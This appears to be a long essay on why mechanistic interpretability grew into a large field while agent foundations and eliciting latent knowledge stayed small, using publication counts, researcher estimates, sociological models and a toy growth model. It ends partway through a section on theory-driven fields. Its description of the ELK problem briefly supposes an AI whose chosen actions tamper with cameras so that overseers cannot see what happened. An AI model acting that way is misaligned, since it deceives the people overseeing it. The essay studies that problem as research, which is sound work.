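# Why mechanistic interpretability reached critical mass while agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge did not

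## The three research programmes and the meaning of critical mass

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than their overseers. Mechanistic interpretability, agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are three research programmes within it. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and trust their successors. ELK is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI promoted all three. Interpretability grew into a large field with its own workshops, guides and recruits, while agent foundations and ELK stayed small.

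### Mechanistic interpretability

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network produces the right outputs. Developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the algorithm that the finished weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that algorithm. Chris Olah's group at OpenAI published the field's founding essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), in March 2020, while studying a network that recognises images. The essay was about what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and the connections between them. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a classifier's answer but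 do not explain how the network computed the answer from them. In 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to the AI company Anthropic, the work shifted to language models.

The programme's basic objects are features and circuits. At each layer, a network holds its intermediate results as a list of numbers called activations. A *feature* is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to some concept, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. In the simplest case, the pattern is a direction φ, and the dot product φ·h(x) measures how strongly the feature is present in h(x), the vector of activations for an input x. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour connected with the concept. Researchers look for directions as well as single neurons because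 many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

A *circuit* is part of the network's computation drawn as a graph, with features or components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. In the image network, for example, one circuit builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. Many of the circuits Olah's group studied had fewer than a dozen features.

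It is less clear what would count as success. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which a valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain and yield falsifiable predictions. Some researchers want a complete causal account of a model's computation, while others, as Barez and colleagues report, will settle for tools that monitor or steer a model without one.

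### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, launched this programme in December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented it along with six supporting papers. In July 2016, MIRI titled the overview paper "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) claim that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its makers, which may find strategies that no tester imagined. They also want a formal understanding, consisting of a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why that system should solve it. MIRI took on the problem statement, which can be developed before such systems exist, while the explanation has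 to wait until they do.

Agent foundations researchers want to do for intelligent agents in general what Claude Shannon did for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised solution using game trees and backtracking. No machine can build the full tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work.

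Three of the agenda's questions give its flavour:

- **Counterfactuals.** A deterministic agent will take exactly one action. To choose well it has to compare that action with others it will never take, so what does "what would happen if" mean for those?

- **Logical uncertainty.** Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know where the ball will come out, because working through the consequences takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses. What should replace it?

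- **Vingean reflection.** How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself, given that it cannot work out in advance what the successor will do? If both rely on formal logic there is a further obstacle, which comes from Gödel's proof that a sufficiently powerful consistent system cannot establish its own consistency.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later restated the programme for newcomers using two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head and never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, already provides a theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives an environment described by a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Emmy lives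 inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff and can alter herself. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

ELK began as a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses roughly this problem. Suppose that developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then choose the actions whose predicted images look best, and that some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. How can the developers train the model to report what it internally represents about the tampering when the images don't reveal it?

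According to ARC, the core difficulty is to learn a mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's. In the forum discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, Ajeya Cotra explained that a thief might steal a diamond with technology no human could follow, and the model would only have to report that the diamond is gone, not explain the technology. The standard of success is still demanding, because ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another looks for a scenario in which it would fail. If the second researcher finds a plausible one, the first has to try again. ARC has since moved to a more mathematical agenda that grew out of the same problem.

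Agent foundations and the original ELK problem are both *conceptual agendas*, whose main task is to find the right definitions and arguments. They also overlap in content. ARC describes the core difficulty of ELK as closely related to "ontology identification". Soares and Fallenstein listed a problem under that name in 2014, which was how to find goals stated in one set of concepts within a world-model built from another.

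### Critical mass

In nuclear physics, critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. A research field reaches critical mass when it is large enough to keep replacing and adding researchers without a continued outside push. Its members train students, the students find positions, and their results attract more researchers. When funders or organisers bring this about deliberately, with money, training, meetings, tools or prizes, the result is *engineered critical mass*.

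A field can grow fast without having reached critical mass. Suppose a field of 100 researchers loses 15 people a year, trains 10 replacements and gains another 25 through a philanthropic fellowship. It grows by 20 per cent a year, but would start to shrink by 5 per cent a year if the fellowship closed. The test is what happens when the outside push stops, which is hard to apply because nearly all research depends on outside funding. It is reasonable to count support as a push when a funder gives it in order to make that particular field exist, but not when the field wins it in open competition for grants, students and jobs.

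Interpretability has not clearly passed that test. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that effective altruism charities have given millions in grants for it. If the alignment community lost interest, they write, many researchers might leave and some of the money could disappear, but others would probably carry on. This is a forecast by two people who know the field well, and it is the closest thing to direct evidence on the question. The answer also depends on who counts as part of the field. Researchers in natural language processing were already analysing the insides of language models by 2016, had their own popular workshop from 2018, and later adopted the word "mechanistic" in large numbers. Some of the apparent growth is therefore a change of label, and that older community would presumably outlast the alignment money.

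Critical mass is also different from fame, which ELK had plenty of. One reviewer of *ARC's first technical report* ranked it among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, and another had entered ARC's contest while still new to the subject. This attention does not mean that ELK could train and keep its own researchers. Critical mass is also different from scientific success, since a handful of people can solve a problem, and a field can sustain itself for decades without delivering what its founders hoped for.

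### Four features and two kinds of check

The usual explanations for the difference in size come down to four features of the work.

The *feedback loop* is the cycle from trying an idea to learning whether it worked. An interpretability researcher who thinks a neuron detects curves can rotate the image and check whether the neuron stops firing. *Decomposability* is how far a problem splits into pieces that one newcomer can finish in weeks or months. A circuit of a dozen features is such a piece. By contrast, Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four subproblems but warn that they are not separate problems, so the division is little help to a student looking for a summer project.

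*Legibility* is how easily outsiders, especially reviewers and employers in machine learning, can judge a piece of work. *Mentorship capacity* is how many newcomers the existing researchers can train at once. Both may cause growth, but they also partly result from it, because a larger field has more mentors and reviewers learn to judge a kind of paper by seeing many of them.

Discussions of feedback tend to conflate two kinds of check. A *correctness check* tests whether a result is true, for example by checking a proof or repeating an experiment. A *relevance check* tests whether a true result bears on the problem it was meant to help with. Interpretability has unusually good tools for checking correctness. Olah and colleagues give seven separate arguments that their curve detectors detect curves. For one of them, they set the weights of an artificial version by hand, following their own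 account of the algorithm, and got much the same behaviour. Proofs in agent foundations can also be strictly checked for correctness.

Relevance is harder to establish than correctness in all three programmes. Soares and Fallenstein concede that results about agents reasoning in formal logic may look irrelevant, since practical agents will have to reason under uncertainty, but they reply that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic versions. It is unclear whether ELK's worst-case scenario resembles any system that developers will build. Many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, which Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". An explanation could meet all four conditions in *Evaluating Explanations* and still be of no use to anyone trying to prevent harm. So when people credit interpretability's growth to fast feedback, they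 mostly mean feedback about correctness.

### What three cases can show

The usual explanations assume that interpretability scores high on all four features and the two conceptual agendas score low on all four. If so, fast feedback alone would account for the outcome, and so would mentorship alone or any other combination of one or more of the four. There are fifteen such combinations, and the three cases fit them all equally well. The cases also fit explanations outside the list, such as the backing of well-funded AI companies, or the luck that language models became important just as the tools for studying them appeared.

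The three cases are also poorly matched. Interpretability is a family of methods that applies to any neural network, agent foundations is a subject, and ELK is a single problem, which nobody should expect to grow like a field. ELK and agent foundations share a central question, so they are not fully independent examples of staying small. MIRI also chose its problems partly because they were "uncrowded". Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because a vibrant community was already studying it. This choice partly explains why agent foundations started small, though it does not explain why it remained so.

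Three cases are better for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If a field grew quickly without some feature, that feature was not necessary for growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, interpretability researchers from the alignment community shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and seldom in academic venues. Acceptance by conferences therefore cannot have started the growth, whatever it did later. Changes within one programme also help rule out explanations, because when researchers turn a conceptual question into an experiment, or offer a prize for it, one or two features change while the subject stays much the same.

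The evidence is of very different kinds. Counts of papers, researchers and meetings measure the gap between the programmes, while models and histories of other fields suggest how large a group must be to sustain itself. Worked problems show what feedback a researcher gets from a day's work in each programme. Public contests, training programme records and conceptual questions recast as experiments come closest to varying one feature at a time. Researchers have also given their own explanations, which are informed but not impartial. Tests of whether interpretability's findings proved useful bear on its relevance, which is the weakest part of the case for it.

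## Counts of papers, researchers and meetings

### Papers

The most systematic count of interpretability papers comes from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), a study of how topics rise and fall across the field. It covers about 80,800 papers accepted to the main programmes of five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025: ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). Khanbayov and Kurban used software to pick key phrases out of titles and authors' keywords, and merged close variants under one label. The label "mechanistic interpretability" covered 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The papers appeared at three of the five conferences.

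Some of that increase came from AI research growing as a whole. The same conferences accepted 12,121 papers in 2023 and 19,800 in 2025. Interpretability's share of those papers still rose almost fivefold, from about one in 930 to about one in 200.

In an earlier count, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of published research, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The much broader phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 for 2024 alone. The counts for "mechanistic interpretability" are rough, since elsewhere in the paper they report only 24 results in total for the phrase in April 2025, fewer than the 35 for those three years combined.

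Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give two reasons why such searches go wrong. One is "exclusion", where a search for a phrase misses people who do the work without using the phrase. For example, probing means training a simple classifier on a network's activations to see what information they hold, and researchers were doing it long before anyone called it mechanistic. Databases also leave out blogs and forums, where much of the early work appeared. The other reason is "broadness". Biologists and doctors also look for mechanisms, so a search of the medical database PubMed mostly returned medical papers, including a study of brain tumours. The conference count mostly avoids broadness, but it omits workshops and EMNLP, a large language-processing conference.

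Exclusion also distorts growth rates, because the count rises when researchers relabel existing work as mechanistic. A rough check is possible with Khanbayov and Kurban's data. The plain label "interpretability" had 4.4 times as many papers in its busiest year between 2023 and 2025 as in 2022, while the conferences' total output grew by a factor of 2.3 at most. If researchers had only been relabelling, the count for the plain label should have stagnated. Relabelling therefore probably inflated the figure for mechanistic interpretability, but it cannot account for all of it.

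Agent foundations researchers publish much of their work as forum posts, so a count of conference papers would be a poor measure of that programme. Staff estimates are more useful for comparing all three programmes.

### Researchers

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers all three programmes. The reviewers sorted a year of papers and posts into about 70 research agendas and, for most of them, estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. They spent about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of it, so the estimates are informed guesses, but the same people made them in the same way for every programme.

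The estimate for "reverse engineering", the attempt to recover the circuits inside a model, is 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (FTEs). "Sparse coding", a family of methods for splitting a network's activations into separate features, has an estimate of 50 to 100. The entry for agent foundations lists eight names and no estimate, but several closely related entries have estimates. "Tiling agents", which studies how an agent can modify itself or build successors without losing its goals, has 1 to 10 FTEs. So does "natural abstractions", a theory of how minds form concepts and whether one mind's concepts translate into another's. The learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems, has 3. The lowest estimate for reverse engineering is ten times the highest for tiling agents. Adding the estimates together would count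 many people more than once, because they appear in several entries.

The size of ELK depends on what one counts as ELK. Arb Research lists ARC's present work under "heuristic explanations", with 1 to 10 FTEs and five named researchers. This is the closest thing to a headcount for ARC, although the estimate covers the topic, not ARC's staff. Arb Research estimates 20 to 40 FTEs for a separate entry, "extracting latent knowledge", which it lists under interpretability rather than theory. Most of the papers in that entry are experiments on language models. This experimental offshoot has grown larger than any of the agent foundations entries, while work on the problem as ARC first posed it has stayed tiny.

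The review probably undercounts conceptual work. Its compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", and they did not look at privately circulated drafts. But these omissions are unlikely to hide a tenfold difference.

The annual review's link counts are a misleading measure of the field's growth, because much of their increase came from more thorough searching. The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800, but the reviewers estimate that technical AI safety grew by only about 20 per cent a year.

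There is less evidence about funding, because Arb Research names funders but does not collate public funding figures. It lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly", with AI companies and philanthropic funds as examples. For the learning-theoretic agenda, it lists two philanthropic funders and two British public bodies.

### Meetings

Mechanistic interpretability had its first academic workshop at ICML in 2024. The organisers' announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. The second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026.

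Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop more than doubled between its second and third editions, which were only seven months apart. But the programme chairs thought a noticeable share of the new submissions looked AI-generated, so the number of submissions is becoming a poor guide to the number of researchers. Adding workshop papers to conference papers could also count the same work twice, because the workshop's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomed work that the main conference had already accepted. Competition for workshop slots was rising across machine learning. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and scheduled 44 workshops. The interpretability organisers won one of those slots, which is the kind of support a self-sustaining field would be expected to attract.

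Meetings on the conceptual side are smaller. Iliad, which organises conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, planned Agent Foundations 2026, the third in its series, for about 35 people over five days in March at Carnegie Mellon University. The same organisers describe their broader conference, ILIAD 2026, as an event for more than 100 people, but that figure covers at least six topics, including agent foundations, singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how networks learn) and AI debate.

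| | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations and related entries | ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated FTEs, 2025 (Arb Research) | Reverse engineering: 100–200. Sparse coding: 50–100 | Tiling agents: 1–10. Natural abstractions: 1–10. Learning-theoretic agenda: 3 | Heuristic explanations (ARC): 1–10. Extracting latent knowledge: 20–40 |
| Papers and posts listed, December 2024 to November 2025 (Arb Research) | Reverse engineering: 33. Sparse coding: 44 | Agent foundations: 10. Tiling agents: 4. Natural abstractions: 10. Learning-theoretic agenda: 6 | Heuristic explanations (ARC): 5. Extracting latent knowledge: 9 |
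| Dedicated meeting | Over 600 attended, NeurIPS 2025 | About 35 planned, March 2026 | No figure |

The gap looks narrower in papers and posts than in staff, partly because the reviewers kept only about 700 of more than 2,000 links, and because a forum post counts the same as a conference paper. The two meeting figures also measure different things. The 600 were mostly people who were already at a giant conference and could walk into the room, whereas 35 was the size the organisers chose in advance for an event that people had to apply to and travel to.

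### The closure of MIRI's agent foundations team

Agent foundations lost its main institutional home in 2024. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time because AI had advanced so quickly. The leadership considered but rejected giving the team a new focus or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with its own restricted funding.

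In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The decision process, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

The loss of agent foundations' largest backer is the closest the record comes to a test of critical mass. The field survived, but at a very small size and with help from new backers. Arb Research names only Demski under tiling agents in 2025, and the agent foundations conferences continued. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired two researchers for learning-theoretic work while MIRI was moving away from mathematical research. They are two of the three people Arb Research names for that agenda. When one employer can account for most of an agenda, the agenda's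 headcount reflects a few hiring decisions and is a poor measure of its ability to recruit.

### Whether interpretability's growth sustains itself

Rising totals alone cannot show that interpretability has reached critical mass. Better evidence would be that recent entrants were training a growing share of new researchers, or that growth continued after a major funder or fellowship withdrew. The counts above measure neither. It would also be evidence if interpretability kept growing while neighboring topics slowed, but so far those topics have been growing rapidly too.

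Khanbayov and Kurban list ten topics that surged in 2025, and mechanistic interpretability ranks ninth with a 3.7-fold rise. Papers on language models that look up documents before answering grew 4.4-fold, and papers on state space models, an alternative to the usual language model architecture, grew 3.8-fold. Few people would attribute all these surges to fast feedback and good mentoring.

Surges of this kind often fade. Khanbayov and Kurban set criteria for identifying topics about to take off: a topic had to be recent, have grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, have appeared at three or more of the conferences, and have between 5 and 300 papers a year. Of the 71 topics that met these criteria in 2022, 19 had at least tripled by 2025. Federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on many separate devices, was among those that levelled off. Mechanistic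 interpretability met the criteria in 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Judging by the 2022 topics, its chance of tripling is roughly one in four, twice the rate for topics in general.

They also attribute interpretability's growth to demand from outside the field. Companies and governments are using large language models in medicine, law and national security, and the more that depends on a model's answer, the more people want to know why it gave that answer. They think this demand sustains interpretability, and they expect it to produce a flatter and longer growth curve than most fashionable topics have had.

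Papers with a language-model keyword rose fourfold, from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, while mechanistic interpretability papers rose nearly eightfold, so the ratio of interpretability papers to language-model papers roughly doubled. If demand for interpretability had grown in proportion to language-model research, and nothing else had contributed, the ratio would have stayed level. Either demand for explanations grew faster than research on the models, or something else contributed to the rise. The relabelling of older work may also have contributed. The counts are consistent with any mixture of these.

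If interpretability grew because of demand, as its subject became commercially and politically important, then giving agent foundations better mentors or quicker feedback might achieve very little. But demand does not explain everything. Companies and governments presumably want AI systems that report what they know, which is the aim of ELK, yet only a handful of people work on ARC's version. Researchers went mainly to the version they could test on existing language models. Demand may have attracted people to a subject, but whether they could find something to do there depended on the form of the problem.

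Separating these influences would require career records showing who trained each new researcher, who funded their first two or three years, and whether they were still in the field after their first grant ran out.

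## How research fields grow: models and historical cases

Without such career records, the best guide is research by sociologists and historians on other groups and sciences. The sociologists did not develop their theories with AI alignment in mind, so applying them to the three programmes takes some guesswork. The histories are easier to apply because they include several fields that grew large without fast experiments.

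### Thresholds and start-up costs

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the number or proportion of others who must join first. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the crowd is almost identical, but nobody follows the first person and the riot ends with one rioter.

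Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below x. If a share r(t) is rioting at step t, the share rioting at the next step is r(t+1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applies the same model to strikes, migration and the spread of inventions.

Entering a research field is like joining the riot in Granovetter's model, because the risk falls as others join. A student who enters a field of five people may find nobody to examine the thesis or offer a job afterwards. Interpretability had people who would have done the work alone, and then enough others at each higher threshold for the field to keep growing. Agent foundations also had people willing to start, but it may have lacked people who would join a field of 20 and not a field of 5. If so, its small size is poor evidence that researchers found the subject uninteresting, since Granovetter's main point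 is that it is risky to infer individual preferences from group outcomes. The model's weakness is that it takes thresholds as given, so it can fit almost any outcome after the fact unless someone measures them.

Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, look instead at what each contribution achieves. Their example is residents phoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 0.4 probability of a repair, the second raises it to 0.7 and the third to 0.8, so each later call adds less. In a poor area with little political influence, it takes 20 calls to reach 0.01 and another 20 to reach 0.1, but the next 20 raise the probability to 0.9. Returns increase in this second case, but most efforts of this kind fail because the early calls achieve so little that nobody wants to be among the first 40 callers. They succeed when a small,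 committed core makes the early contributions, or when people agree that either everyone will contribute or nobody will.

The first interpretability researchers spent thousands of hours tracing neurons by hand, and later entrants could reuse their methods. In agent foundations, the early period when effort yields little may be much longer, because half a theory of how an agent can trust its successor might be of no practical use. ARC's worst-case standard for ELK is even stricter, since a partly successful method does not count. Oliver and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that both programmes would depend on a core group willing to contribute for a long time without visible results. MIRI did so for almost ten years and then stopped.

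However, the theory is about goods that everyone shares, such as a repaired road, and researchers also want private rewards such as publications and jobs. A paper on a circuit helps its author's career whether or not it makes any AI system safer. Interpretability could therefore grow quickly because of these rewards while additional work still contributed little to safety.

The size of the recruiting pool matters too. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell argue that when a shared good costs about the same however many people use it, larger groups are more likely to provide it, because they are more likely to include a few people with unusual interest and resources. Software fits this description well, since a tool for inspecting activations takes the same work to write for ten users as for ten thousand. Anyone in machine learning might want to build one,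 whereas agent foundations draws on the much smaller number of mathematicians and philosophers who care about idealised agents.

### Uncertain tasks and dependent colleagues

The sociologist of science Richard Whitley compared fields along two dimensions, which *Scientific fields as epistemic regimes* (Gläser, Laudel and colleagues, 2018) summarises. *Mutual dependence* is how much researchers need results and recognition from particular colleagues. *Task uncertainty* has two parts, technical and strategic. Technical uncertainty is high when methods are personal and results can be interpreted in several ways. Strategic uncertainty is high when nobody is sure which problems matter.

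Stephan Fuchs later used these dimensions to predict how competition affects a field. *A diachronic study of historiography* (Colavizza, 2018) describes his four predicted outcomes. High dependence with high uncertainty leads to permanent discovery, and high dependence with low uncertainty leads to specialisation, in which narrow results accumulate. Low dependence with high uncertainty leads to fragmentation. If both are low, the field stagnates.

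Interpretability comes closest to specialisation. Its researchers share models and software, build on one another's methods and can repeat one another's experiments. But strategic uncertainty is still high because they have not agreed on what counts as a successful explanation.

The theory predicts that agent foundations will be fragmented. Proofs are unambiguous, but the choice of what to prove is very uncertain, and someone working on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has little need for results about natural abstractions. The separate agendas in Arb Research's review, each with a handful of people, seem to fit this prediction. But the reviewers sorted all of AI safety into agendas, so some of the separation comes from their method.

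ELK fits the theory worst. Everyone working on ARC's original problem faced the same question and depended on the same few judges, which should have led to permanent discovery. Fuchs argues that competition drives a field toward permanent discovery, and perhaps too few researchers worked on ELK to create enough competition.

Another concept from Gläser and colleagues, *yield*, may explain more. It is the number of different studies that a research object makes possible. A language model has a very high yield, because each of its behaviours can be the subject of a separate project. ELK's story of a thief, a diamond and a tampered camera has a low yield, because once somebody has found the decisive counterexample to a strategy, there is less left for the next person to find.

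All these placements are judgements. Gläser and colleagues note that researchers have no scale for saying how strongly they depend on others, and that technical uncertainty can vary a lot within a field. Attempts to measure these dimensions are at an early stage. *Exploring the social organization of the sciences* (2025) uses authors' statements of who did what on almost 700,000 publications, but its first results cover only medicine.

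A test of Fuchs's prediction also gave mixed results. His theory implies that history should fragment, so Colavizza measured how tightly articles in five historical specialisms were connected to one another from the 1950s to 2016. The articles shared fewer references over time, as the theory predicts. Their titles and abstracts stayed about as similar, though Colavizza had less data on that. Historians may have kept a common vocabulary while citing different works. Agent foundations researchers could do the same, and a shared vocabulary might hold together a field whose members seldom use each other's theorems.

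### Research technology

Another sociologist, Randall Collins, tried to explain why natural scientists make discoveries quickly and then agree about them, while social scientists do neither. He argued that natural scientists inherit a lineage of research technology. They take an instrument that works, modify it and use the new version to produce phenomena that nobody has seen before. Old disputes fade because the next discovery brings more prestige than another argument about the last one. Collins ruled out empirical research as the cause because natural scientists were doing it long before this pattern appeared in seventeenth-century Europe.

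Interpretability has a lineage of this kind, in which researchers keep adapting tools for inspecting activations and each new tool reveals new features to study. Collins's theory correctly predicts rapid discovery here, but it also predicts consensus, which has developed more slowly. Agent foundations has no instruments, so on a literal reading of the theory it should look like philosophy, with long disputes and few settled results. But a proof technique can also pass from one researcher to the next and produce new results each time, and some fields of pure theory have grown this way.

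### How collaboration networks join up

Luís Bettencourt, a physicist, and David Kaiser, a historian of physics, looked for the moment when a collection of researchers becomes a field. In their networks, each author is a point, and a line joins any two authors who have written a paper together. A young field consists of small, separate groups. In a successful field, these groups eventually merge into a giant component, a connected group that contains most of the authors.

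Before that happens, authors gain more collaborators on average. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, found that the number of collaboration links grows roughly as A·N^α, where N is the number of authors and A and α are constants for each field. If α is above 1, the network becomes denser as it grows. For cosmological inflation, a theory of the early universe, α was 1.38, so links per author rose by about 30 per cent each time the number of authors doubled. For research on prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, α was 1.12, so they rose by about 9 per cent.

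Collaboration networks in theoretical fields became connected faster than those in biomedical fields. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest this is because postdoctoral jobs in physics are shorter, so young physicists move more often and carry collaborations with them. They describe the idea as preliminary.

Cold fusion, whose researchers claimed to produce nuclear fusion in simple tabletop equipment, is the one failure in the sample. The field had experiments, 871 publications and 1,637 authors, but α was 0.99 and the islands never merged. Quantum computing had no common framework before 1994–95, and its network grew slowly without becoming denser. Quantum algorithms, a theoretical advance, changed that. In these two cases, shared concepts and techniques mattered more than whether the work was experimental.

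A later paper, *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), estimated how many authors each field had when its separate groups of researchers merged. The estimates were 18 for H5N1 influenza, 114 for cosmological inflation, 171 for quantum computing, 915 for string theory and 6,285 for sustainability science, so there is evidently no single size at which fields form. The merging appears to be general, since *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found it in a large number of fields drawn from more than 189,000 articles.

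If this pattern holds for the three programmes, co-authorship should link most interpretability researchers in a single network, while researchers on the two conceptual agendas should still be in small, separate groups. Mapping co-authorship would be a fairly easy way to test this, but the map would need to include forum discussions, where many agent foundations researchers exchange ideas without co-authoring papers. Even a positive result would show little about the value of the work. Bettencourt and Kaiser regard a connected network as probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, because very large collections of papers and patents also form connected networks without being a single field.

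If agent foundations is like quantum computing before 1994, its present size is a poor predictor of its future. But almost all the fields in the sample succeeded, so it cannot be used to estimate how many others never found the unifying idea they needed.

### A small model of growth

A simple model can combine several of these ideas. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real field.

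Suppose that over a career each mentor trains m newcomers. A share p of them finish a visible result, such as a paper that an employer can judge, and a share q of those later become mentors. Each mentor then produces

R = m × p × q

new mentors. The field grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, much as an epidemic does. The three factors correspond loosely to features of the work. Mentorship capacity sets m. Fast feedback and problems that split into small pieces both raise p. Legibility raises q, because people whose work outsiders can judge are more likely to find positions from which they can teach.

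Now let newcomers benefit from shared tools, and let the tools improve as the field grows. If N is the number of people in the field, suppose that

p = 0.6N / (N + 50).

A newcomer to a tiny field almost never finishes anything. In a field of 50, p is 0.3, and it approaches 0.6 as the field grows. With m = 6 and q = 0.4, the first equation becomes R = 1.44N / (N + 50). R equals 1 when N is about 114, which is the critical mass. The coauthorship network in cosmological inflation also joined up at 114 authors, but this is a coincidence, because that figure measures who wrote papers together, not whether mentors replaced themselves.

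In another hypothetical field, even well-equipped newcomers seldom finish anything, so the ceiling on p is 0.3 instead of 0.6. R is then half as large at every field size and stays below 0.72.

| People in the field | R with a ceiling of 0.6 | R with a ceiling of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 114 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 1.31 | 0.65 |

Suppose a funder brings each field up to 150 people and then leaves. If each field's total size changes in proportion to its number of mentors, the grant has brought the field with the higher ceiling to critical mass, and it keeps growing to 162, 178 and then 200 people over three generations. The other field shrinks to 81, 36 and then 11 people over the same period, so the grant enlarged it only temporarily.

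Small differences in the ceiling change the critical mass a lot. With the same m and q, lowering the ceiling to 0.5 raises the critical mass from 114 to 250, and lowering it to 0.45 raises it to 625. Below about 0.42, there is no critical mass. Two fields could therefore offer newcomers fairly similar prospects and still end up very different in size.

Other factors can make up for a low ceiling. If each mentor could train ten newcomers instead of six, the field with the 0.3 ceiling would have a critical mass of 250. A field can also survive indefinitely below critical mass if outsiders keep arriving. With six newcomers per mentor and the 0.3 ceiling, about 27 arrivals in each generation would keep a field at 40 people. The field would look stable, but it would shrink if the arrivals stopped.

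The model leaves out much, including the commercial demand that may have drawn people into interpretability. It also has no term for relevance, so newcomers raise R as much by producing correct, publishable but useless results as by solving the problem the field set out to solve.

### Fields that grew on theory

Fast experiments are one way to raise p, but there must be others, because several fields of pure theory have not stayed small.

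**Computational complexity** is the study of how much time and memory problems require. In 1971 Stephen Cook considered the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, now known as NP. He proved that a fast method for one of them, the satisfiability problem in logic, would give a fast method for all of them. In 1972 Richard Karp published a list of 21 problems with this property, which is called NP-completeness. Many were already familiar to people who designed schedules or networks. A 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson listed more than 300.

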